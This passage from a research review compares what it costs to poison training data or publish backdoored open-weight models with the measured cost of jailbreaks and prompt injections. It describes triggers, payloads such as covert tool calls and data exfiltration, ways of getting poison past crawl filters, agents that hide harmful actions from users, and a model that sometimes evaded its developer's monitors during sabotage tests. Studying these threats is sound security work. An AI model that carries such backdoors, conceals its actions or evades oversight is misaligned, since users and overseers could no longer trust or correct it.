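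The researchers scored each behaviour from 0 to 1 and measured how much the score rose during fine-tuning. The table converts their regression results into the expected difference for a model ten times as large, assuming they used natural logarithms. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if model size made no difference.

| Poisoned behaviour | Extra increase in score for a model ten times as large | *p*-value |
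|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Negativity about Joe Biden | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The evidence is weakest for the insecure code, the only one of the three with a trigger that testers could miss. Most of the OpenAI models that Bowen and colleagues tested separately didn't learn this backdoor either, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree from 100 poisoned examples.

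In Google's Gemma-2 series, by contrast, larger versions appeared less susceptible. The team can't tell whether the large versions are unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable, though the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Without Gemma-2, the trend for the code backdoor also becomes statistically significant after the first pass through the data. But excluding the one series that contradicts a trend will make the trend look stronger, so this result only modestly supports the idea that larger models acquire backdoors more easily.

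### Thresholds in preference training

*Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the answer pairs used in direct preference optimization (DPO). The researchers added a trigger to some prompts and swapped the two answers, so that training favoured the harmful one. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data, about 212 of 42,537 pairs, was enough to get harmful answers. Earlier experiments with reinforcement learning from human feedback had needed at least 4 per cent, which would be about 1,700 pairs in this dataset.

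Much of that difference comes from how the attacker chooses the pairs. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean model with DPO and then poisoned the pairs that it separated most strongly. They asked GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of the poisoned model's answers from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, a Llama 2 model scored as follows:

| Poisoned share | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
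|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 4.3 |

An attacker who picked pairs at random therefore had to poison about 4 per cent of the data under DPO too. Selecting pairs in a similar way had not helped in the earlier reinforcement learning experiments, so DPO may still be the easier target for an attacker who can choose which pairs to poison. But the most useful pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for two other 7-billion-parameter models, so an attacker who prepared on the wrong model could lose much of the advantage. The team tested only one dataset size, so the experiment can't show whether 212 pairs would still be enough in a larger dataset.

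### The cost of choosing the best poison

*Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of examples to poison affects an attack on fine-tuning. With the model, clean data and number of poisoned examples unchanged, the attack success rate ranged from 3 to 80 per cent depending on which examples the researchers poisoned. The best individual examples don't necessarily make the best set, and there are about 10²¹ ways to pick 9 examples from 900 candidates, far too many to test.

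Their method fine-tunes a model on a few hundred random sets and trains a small predictor on the results. The predictor ranks hundreds of thousands of other sets, and the attacker tests only the most promising ones by fine-tuning on them. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with 100 to 200 clean examples:

| Payload | Poisoned examples | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | Selected with 1,500 runs |
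|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 4 | 4% | 39% | 72% |
| Writing a destructive command | 5 | 39% | 76% | 92% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 2 | 28% | 52% | 67% |

Each run took about three minutes on one H200 processor. Muhamed and colleagues put the total for one of these small benchmarks at about 76 GPU-hours, or roughly $75 to $150 of cloud computing. A run with more clean data took 40 minutes, so 1,500 of those would need 1,000 GPU-hours. The team avoided most of that computation by training the predictor on small runs and testing only about ten sets at full scale. This raised the attack success rate from the average for random sets on all three payloads: from 20 to 80 per cent on the first, 29 to 69 per cent on the second and 34 to 58 per cent on the third.

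Selection is useful mainly to an attacker who can place only a handful of examples, since one who can easily add another hundred has little need for it. It also requires a good imitation of the victim's fine-tuning. When the team tested the selected sets on nine other models, the sets beat random ones on six models for two of the payloads and on only four for the destructive command.

A few well-chosen poisoned examples can affect even a very large model. In Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, two chosen examples among 200 clean ones gave an attack success rate of 72 per cent, compared with an average of 16 per cent for random pairs. The payload was a fixed refusal sentence, which is much easier to teach than a new skill.

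Despite the finding that clean data gives little protection, the share of poisoned data can decide whether an attack succeeds under some training methods, especially when the attacker has barely enough examples. In one test with full-batch training, the attack success rate fell to zero when the team doubled the clean data and kept the poison the same. Each step of full-batch training averages over the entire dataset, so doubling the clean examples nearly halves the weight of each poisoned one. With the small batches developers normally use, the same data produced attack success rates of up to 71 per cent in individual runs.

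### More complex payloads

*SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly use one of its software tools. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached an attack success rate of 90 per cent, even when poison made up 49 per cent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 examples. This again suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, but the number was roughly ten times what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn a language switch. The models and success thresholds differ, so only part of the gap may be due to the payload.

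The share of poisoned data still affected stealth. Among successfully backdoored models trained on at least as much clean data as poisoned data, 31 of 36 produced the payload on no more than 2 per cent of prompts without the trigger. Models trained on less clean data were more likely to produce the payload without the trigger. A developer who adds clean data may therefore make such a backdoor harder to notice without preventing it.

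Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, combined a complex payload with full post-training, which the 250-document experiment lacked. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poison, and then turned them into agents that operate a computer through text commands. Post-training used only clean data and included supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. One trigger was a string of rare characters, and the other was any file path containing a certain company's name. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries:

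| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare characters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the attack as successful if at least one of 32 tries works makes it look stronger than the usual measure would. If every try had the same chance of success, 92.7 per cent would correspond to about 8 per cent per try, and 10.5 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. The true average success rates per try could be higher, because some prompts work better than others.

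Post-training did not remove the backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the rate for the company name was 92.0 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent at the end of post-training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models. The most effective poison was ordinary prose, so a filter that looks for imitation chat transcripts would miss it.

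The 250-document figure doesn't apply to this payload. Poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data took 100 million tokens, about 240 times as much as the 250 documents contain, yet the rare-character trigger worked on only about a tenth of prompts. At 0.0005 per cent, close to the amount in the 250 documents, the largest model still produced the command sometimes. Success rose with model size even though all three models had the same training data, which fits the view that larger models are easier to poison. But Hu and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so they can't tell whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for this payload.

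All of these pretraining experiments are small by current standards. Olmo 3's pretraining data was almost 23 times as large as the largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' 250-document experiment, and it came to more than 180 tokens per parameter, compared with at most 40 in the experiment. Souly and colleagues also spread their poisoned documents throughout pretraining, whereas Olmo 3 trained on at least 150 billion more tokens after its web data, and a backdoor could fade during that further training.

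## Measurements of the web and of model supply: what it costs to get the poison in

In most of the training experiments, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves, but a real attacker first has to get it there. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, point out that a vast earlier literature assumed an attacker could do this, and they set out to measure what it would take.

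### Lapsed domain names

Many image datasets contain web addresses instead of images. LAION-400M, for example, lists 408 million addresses, each with a caption for the picture found there. Anyone who wants to train on it downloads the pictures from the original websites. Some of those websites' domain names have lapsed, and anyone can register a lapsed name. The new owner can't change the captions but can choose which pictures later downloaders receive.

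At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M for at most $60 a year. That is about 40,000 pictures, or roughly seven for a cent. Older datasets tend to have a larger share of lapsed addresses, but the newer ones are so much bigger that the same money buys far more pictures. The last two columns are lower bounds, and the last one multiplies the share by the size of the dataset:

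| Dataset | Released | Share on lapsed domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Pictures for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |

Even a new dataset is exposed. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that some of its domains had already lapsed, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses.

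The attack affects only people who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domains. To find out how many do, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They then tested whether replacing pictures this way could affect a model. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025 per cent) from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total, then trained an image-recognition model on the altered data. Attempts to make the model mistake a particular picture for an object of the attacker's choice worked 60 per cent of the time. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a particular harmless picture as indecent worked more than 90 per cent of the time. Each attack affected only one target picture chosen in advance, so the $1,000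 would not have bought a trigger that works on any input.

### Wikipedia snapshots

Wikipedia forbids crawlers to copy its live site and instead publishes a complete snapshot twice a month. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is copied before they undo it stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. In 18 months of edit history, about 32 per cent of reversals came more than an hour after the edit.

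From these figures they estimated that at least 6.5 per cent of well-timed malicious edits would end up in a snapshot of the English Wikipedia. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, and most were higher than for English. The researchers made no edits themselves. Their estimate leaves out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which would lower the figure, and repeated attempts on the same article, which would raise it.

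If 6.5 per cent of malicious edits end up in a snapshot, an attacker would need to make about 3,800 edits to poison 250 articles. Wikipedia records every edit publicly, and someone who made thousands of bad edits in a day would probably attract attention. The attacker would also have to guess which snapshot a developer will use.

Wikipedia has become a much smaller part of the training data. It supplied over 75 per cent of the words used to train BERT, an early language model from Google, but Graf and colleagues put it at 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, the pretraining data for Olmo 3. Such a small share would make Wikipedia a poor target if an attacker needed to poison a fixed share of the data, but it matters much less if 250 documents are enough.

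### Defences since 2023

The defence against lapsed domains is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainers publish a hash for each picture, and the downloading program discards any picture that no longer matches its hash. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of LAION-400M, three larger LAION datasets, CC-3M and Conceptual 12M began to publish hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to the most popular downloading program, but the check is optional.

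Publishing hashes doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but most of the scripts people used to download the datasets didn't check them. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, came without hashes.

Checking pictures against their original hashes also discards data. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would therefore discard 1.8 million pictures, probably mostly because websites had resized or re-encoded them. COYO-700M uses a fingerprint that ignores small changes, but an attacker can design a picture to match it.

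For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5 per cent of them from a single badly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any reversals made in the meantime, which would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50 to 90 per cent. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that Wikipedia adopted either proposal.

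These defences need a trusted original or a moderator. Most web pages have neither, and they supply most of the text for language models.

### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues measured how much text planted in comment sections would reach a training set. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, replaced existing comments in the stored copies with planted text, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Olmo 3. The table follows 190,000 pages through these steps:

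| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Text extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

The three filters together keep 5.5 per cent of the pages, so the inclusion probability is

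*p* = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent.) To get 250 documents into the training set, an attacker would need 250/0.0013, or about 190,000 attempts.

Most of these attempts fail because the page has no comment section, which a program can detect without posting anything. The attacker would post only about 6,500 comments, and one in 25 would survive. In this respect, the figure of 190,000 makes the attack look harder than it is.

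Other omissions make the attack look easier. Only 23 per cent of the pages with comments had forms that accept them without an account, and an attacker limited to those forms would need more than 800,000 pages. Graf and colleagues didn't measure how many comments moderators or spam filters would delete, because they avoided posting on real websites and tested posting only on private copies of WordPress. The calculation also leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns to a page after someone posts on it, since all the sampled pages came from a finished crawl.

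Better writing doesn't seem to help planted comments survive filtering. When GPT-4.1 revised them over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, survival did not rise significantly, probably because the filters score the whole page and a comment of about 40 words barely changes that score. Choosing better pages might help more. Graf and colleagues warn that developers who publish their sources and filters make those pages easier to choose, and that an attacker could more easily saturate the web in a language with little online text. They do not establish how much an attacker would gain.

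A developer could prevent this by removing comments before training, but that would also remove useful discussions. Website owners could require an account to comment or limit how often people post. WordPress runs 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so a change to WordPress would cover most of them.

### Why 190,000 attempts may not buy a backdoor

The figure of 190,000 comes from combining two experiments whose documents differed greatly in length. The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. Matching the total length of their 250 documents would take about 8,400 surviving comments, and therefore over 6 million attempts. Neither experiment tested whether short documents implant a backdoor as effectively as long ones, so it is unclear whether the attacker needs that much text.

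Souly and colleagues' gibberish payload is also unlikely to survive if the developer has a language model rewrite the web text before training. Graf and colleagues tested this step on pages that had already passed the filters, with GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter. The last column divides 190,000 by the survival rate, as if the developer trained only on the rewritten text:

| Planted text | Survives rewriting | Attempts for 250 documents |
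|---|---|---|
| A claim that one company is better than another | 65.3% | 290,000 |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | 6.7% | 2.8 million |
| A trigger followed by gibberish | 1.2% | 16 million |
| A trigger followed by the prompt repeated word for word | 1.0% | 19 million |

For the harmful answers, the table counts documents that kept the trigger. The harmful content survived in 70 per cent of documents, usually without the trigger. A model trained on these documents might learn to give harmful answers to everyone, which a tester would notice much more easily. A trigger based on a topic would probably survive rewriting better than a rare string, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the topic.

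The planted claims survive best, but their effect largely disappears during post-training. In Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model, poison at 0.1 per cent of all tokens raised the preference for the attacker's company from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning on clean data, the poisoned model was less than 3 points above the clean one. When the researchers wrote the poison as plain text, without conversation markers, no effect remained at this size. Plain text is also the hardest version for a filter to catch, so an attacker may have to choose between getting past the filters and surviving post-training.

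An attacker could need far more attempts to plant a claim than the table suggests, because the required number of documents may grow with the dataset. Even the lowest rate in the experiment, 0.001 per cent, would come to 59 million tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining data, or about 1.2 million surviving comments of 50 tokens each. To get that many, the attacker would have to post about 30 million comments and check nearly 900 million pages.

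### Why advertising failed

An attacker can also pay to put text on other people's pages through advertising, but Graf and colleagues found no advertiser's text in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 stored pages. Of these slots, 92.9 per cent were empty placeholders that a browser fills only when someone opens the page.

They then opened 10,000 pages in a program that runs page code as a browser would. Most ad slots now filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents a crawler can't read as part of the page. About 5.6 per cent contained readable text, all of it topic links generated by Google or stray bits of code. The inclusion probability for this kind of advertising is therefore close to zero, whatever the attacker's budget. The test did not cover paid articles that a website publishes as its own, which appear as ordinary text but require the publisher's agreement.

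### Modified open-weight models

An attacker can avoid the uncertainty of poisoning web data by downloading an open-weight model, fine-tuning it on poisoned examples and publishing the result. This guarantees that the poison enters the training, but the attacker can't be sure that anyone will use the model.

In July 2026, news outlets reported that Katie Paxton-Fear had poisoned an open-weight model for less than $100. She lectures at Manchester Metropolitan University and works for the security company Semgrep. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, which credits The Register, the work took about an hour. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands.

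The $100 price comes from this press coverage. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), published by her employer, Semgrep, argues that nobody can reliably check such models for tampering, but it does not describe the experiment or its cost. Digital Trends does not report an attack success rate or clean accuracy, or identify a trigger. A model that writes unsafe code for everyone is easier to catch than one with a dormant backdoor, so $100 may not be the price of a stealthy attack.

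*The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a better-documented example. Kaplan fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on his own desktop, using about 200 examples generated by another model. The trigger was confidential drug research, and the payload was an email that sent the data to an outside address before the model answered the user's question as usual. He wanted training to take no more than a few minutes and avoided paying for cloud computing. He published the model, which he warns is deliberately weak, but gives no attack success rate.

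Backdooring a larger model need not cost much more. slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a 7-billion-parameter model for under $50 to steal passwords when a certain phrase appeared. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes planting one backdoor in five major models, including a 32-billion-parameter coding model, with one small fine-tune each. The trigger was a concept, which is harder to train than a fixed string because the model can learn to respond to the wrong cue.

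At the top end, planting the backdoors in the Jane Street contest's three large models took roughly $40,000 of computing. Even that is small compared with the estimated $2.75 million to train Olmo 3 from scratch, because an attacker who starts from an open-weight model gets its abilities for free.

### Getting a modified model adopted

Publishing a model costs almost nothing, but its author still has to persuade people to use it. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, shows that models modified by strangers can become popular. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, have "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have been downloaded millions of times. An attacker could therefore reach many users without paying for advertising by offering a feature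 they want.

Those successes don't show how likely a new upload is to succeed, since it has to compete with thousands of similar ones. Users who download a model may not give it access to passwords or confidential files, and an attacker targeting one company needs that company to choose the model. And the largest backdoored coding agent in Zhan and colleagues' experiment had lost most of its ability to fix bugs, so few developers would have kept it for long.

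flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* makes a further objection. A hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so it doesn't affect anyone who downloads the original release and checks its hash. The attacker has to persuade users to switch or take over the account of a publisher they already trust. However, a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since its publication. It gives no protection if the original release already contained the backdoor.

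I found no measured price for getting a poisoned model adopted, but Kaplan's history of Dual_EC_DRBG allows a rough comparison. The US National Security Agency designed this random number generator, and NIST approved it in 2006. Anyone who knew a secret relation between two of its constants could predict its output. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million to make the generator the default in one of its products. NIST withdrew it in 2014. Kaplan doesn't claim that any of this is definitively confirmed. If the report is right, adoption by one trusted supplier cost 100,000 times as much as Paxton-Fear reportedly spent to make her model.

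### Data suppliers and staff

Someone who writes or handles a developer's training data can place poison much more reliably than someone posting comments online. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through fine-tuning. A contractor whose work went straight into the training set could submit that many without unusual effort.

The supplier can also be someone outside the company. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) treats poisoned datasets and poisoned models as two ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's commands. A developer who fine-tunes on a public dataset trusts whoever compiled it, much as one who hires contractors trusts them.

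The web measurements provide little information about what an attacker must spend or risk to get this access. Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who maintain and distribute datasets are honest, and Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the developer's systems. An estimate would have to account for how long it takes to get hired, how likely the attacker is to work on a suitable dataset, and how many bad examples reviewers catch. An employee who turns against the company avoids most of the delay but may lose their job and face prosecution.

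Kaplan describes another kind of insider, who replaces the model's files on the computer where it runs. This insider needs write access to that computer but doesn't have to poison any training data. Someone with that access could often steal the confidential files directly, so they would use a backdoored model mainly to keep stealing files after their access ends.

### Time, uncertainty and exposure

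Waiting costs little money, since an attacker can keep a $60 set of domains for another year for roughly another $60. The bigger drawback is that the attacker can't use the backdoor in the meantime and doesn't know when they will be able to. A comment has to be online when a crawler visits, a developer has to choose that crawl, and the finished model has to reach users. For Olmo 3's copy of Wikipedia, the wait was more than two years, though other developers may use fresher data.

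During the wait, the attacker doesn't know how much of the poison got through. Chance alone is a minor problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with the estimated probability, 190,000 attempts give roughly an even chance of placing at least 250 documents, and only about 206,000 are needed for a 95 per cent chance. But if moderators delete nine comments out of ten, only about 25 documents will get through, far fewer than the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The attacker can post ten times as much to allow for this, but that makes the campaign more conspicuous.

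An attacker who buys lapsed domains gets somewhat better feedback, because their server records each request for a picture. Carlini and colleagues could recognise individual downloads of a dataset from the order of the requests. The attacker still can't tell from the log whether anyone trained a model on the pictures. Someone who publishes a modified model can see how many times it is downloaded, but may never learn how people use it.

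Each route leaves evidence. Domain registrations are dated, Wikipedia keeps a history of edits, and employers know their contractors' names. Comments remain in old crawls even after a website deletes them. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of the same page from different crawls and treating newly added comments as higher risk. Once someone discovers the trigger, they can search those crawls for other pages that contain it.

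The attacker's route determines how much work they must repeat for the next model. Later crawls can collect a surviving comment again without further work by the attacker, though a new filter or rewriting step may remove it. Poison in one company's fine-tuning data reaches a later model only if the company reuses that data. When users move to a newer open-weight model, the attacker can easily modify that one too, but must again persuade users to adopt the modified version.

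## Red-team measurements: what jailbreaks and prompt injections cost by comparison

Someone who attacks a finished model doesn't have to wait for a crawl, a training run and a release, as a poisoner does. Red teams, testers who act as attackers, have measured the work these direct attacks take in hours, dollars or attempts, so the figures need some conversion before anyone can compare them with the price of poisoning.

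### Hours of expert work

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) times how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a method that an attacker can reuse across a wide range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first model to answer requests about biological misuse, using a public technique. The second model took more than 7 hours and required a new technique. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

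Biological misuse is one of the best-defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) puts the time needed to find a jailbreak at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI thinks the difference depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into its defences. More capable models were only slightly harder to attack, and scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in robustness between models.

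The Decoder reports that in 2026, AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. That is close to the seven hours for biological misuse in the earlier test, but the subjects and models differ. These few measurements suggest, at most, that good defences have increased the time needed to develop a jailbreak from minutes to hours.

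### The price of an automated search

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who work with the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI, measured the cost of jailbreaks in dollars. They assembled 1,000 attacks at random from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them public, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. They tried all 1,500 on four leading models in July 2026. They counted an attack as universal if the model complied with at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

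| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) gives the $14,000 as a statistical lower bound. By the sampling formula used earlier for triggers, zero successes in 1,000 random attacks rule out only success rates above about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which may be the most likely to break a well-defended model.

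The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes these prices as fees for using the models. They exclude the work of building FAR.AI's software, which the attacker is assumed to have already. The true number of jailbreaks may be higher than the table shows, because the automatic graders missed 24 per cent of the successes that human labellers identified in a check. But nobody checked whether the harmful answers were accurate.

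A newer model isn't always harder to attack. Grok 4.5 resisted all the expert attacks on biological topics, 10 of which had worked on Grok 4.3, but in the other four fields it was about as vulnerable as its predecessor or more so.

Developers publish less about the attacker's effort. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the company used over 700,000 Nvidia A100-equivalent GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. At the $2 an hour that the Olmo 3 team assumed, this would cost $1.4 million, though an A100 is an older chip and probably rents for less. This is the computing time OpenAI used to look for weaknesses, and an attacker needs to find only one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says the model is significantly more robust to jailbreaks and prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol, but does not give the number of attempts per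 success for either model.

### Attempts per success in contests

In a contest described in *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025), 48 master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva, an Italian model with 7 billion parameters. They succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversation branches, and successful conversations averaged three messages.

Three messages is the length of a success, and it leaves out the failures. The students needed about seven conversations per success, or roughly 21 messages if no two branches shared their opening. In time, 96 hours of work for 185 successes comes to about half an hour each. Minerva was a small model and some of the tasks were mild, such as getting it to reveal a hidden word. Students who simply asked, without any technique, succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations. (One family of techniques in this study has the name "data poisoning",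 but it means planting false or harmful material in the conversation and involves no training.)

Larger contests have tested stronger models used as agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded over 62,000 times, or about once in 29 attempts. Prompt injections planted in outside material worked better than direct requests. When the goal was to leak confidential information, injections succeeded 29.8 per cent of the time and direct requests 7.8 per cent.

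Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, set a harder task. Participants controlled one piece of material that an agent would read, such as an email, code file or web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and then didn't reveal it in its answer to the user. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or once in 31. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 (about 200 attempts per success) to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 12 attempts per success). The organisers offered $40,000 in prizes, or less than $5 per successful attack, but most of the work was probably unpaid.

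Many attempts that failed this test still caused the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and its answer also met the organisers' criteria in about 53 per cent of those cases. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its answer met the criteria only 24 per cent of the time. An attacker who doesn't mind being discovered afterwards would therefore need fewer attempts than these success rates suggest.

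Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for such attacks. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the injection and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would often have to guess both. Newer models may also be harder to attack. When the team reran 2,679 successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

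Once an attack works, the attacker can often reuse it. Participants adapted one template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, to 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models by changing only a few words. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on the other models, but none of those that had beaten the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. An attacker can practise unnoticed on a private copy of an open-weight model, but this may be poor preparation for attacking a well-defended one.

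### Poisoning the documents a model looks up

Many assistants search the web or a company's files before they answer, and add the passages they find to the prompt. An attacker who can edit one of those passages can plant a false claim or an instruction without changing the model's parameters. This is data poisoning only in a loose sense, because the model is not trained on the altered text.

The attack succeeds on a given question with probability

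P(the search finds the document) × P(the model acts on it)

Dziemian and colleagues measured only the second factor, because their scenarios put the planted text directly into the agent's conversation. As an invented example, suppose a search returns the attacker's page for one question in 50 and the model then follows the instruction 3 per cent of the time. The attack would work on about one question in 1,700. A false claim might work more often than an instruction, because the model can repeat it without disobeying its user, but the contest did not test this.

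Planting the text takes much the same work as planting it for a training set, but the attacker avoids most of the later obstacles. A comment that would have failed Olmo 3's filters can still affect an assistant that opens the page. The effect begins as soon as the assistant can find the text, and the attacker can check for it by asking the assistant a question. The effect also ends sooner, because an assistant that reads the live page is exposed only until an editor removes the text.

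### How operators notice direct attacks

A jailbreak or prompt injection has to reach the running system, which gives the system's operator several chances to stop it. The operator can log the input, run it through a classifier, limit how often one account can try, and change the safeguards after an attack succeeds.

Failed attempts help the operator most because each one is another chance to detect the attacker. If a monitor flags each attempt independently with a probability of 5 per cent, the chance of at least one flag is 46 per cent over the 12 attempts needed per success against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than 99.99 per cent over the 200 needed against Claude Opus 4.5. The attacker can spread the attempts over several accounts, but that adds work and may itself look suspicious.

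Real monitors can do much better than 5 per cent on some attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's messages from 91 conversations that contained successful jailbreaks. It flagged 66 per cent as jailbreak attempts, and 78 per cent when it also had a list of known techniques. The test included no innocent conversations, so the monitor's false-alarm rate in ordinary use is unknown.

Operators can also act on what they find. AISI says some companies try to identify and ban malicious users, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to be more cautious with users flagged as high risk. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a defence and tests again. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) agree that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but argue that researchers lack a safe and reliable way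 to report one. A fix may also block only the jailbreak's exact wording. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have blocked the original wording, while the underlying technique often still worked.

A backdoor's trigger passes through the same logs, but if the backdoor is reliable, the attacker needs only one attempt, and "Quartz ledger:" contains nothing a filter would flag. The payload is easier to catch if it is openly harmful. A filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon will block them whether a jailbreak or a backdoor produced them. The attacker gains most when the payload looks like normal work, such as a program with a subtle flaw.

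### When nobody is watching

Injections hidden in web pages avoid some of these controls. The attacker doesn't need an account with the operator, so there is no account to ban, and the user's own messages contain nothing suspicious. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users usually read only the agent's final answer, because the full record of its actions is too long to check. An automatic monitor can read that record, and OpenAI runs one on all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use for outside users. It looks for misbehaviour by the model, so it might also detect a harmful action caused by a backdoor. However, OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

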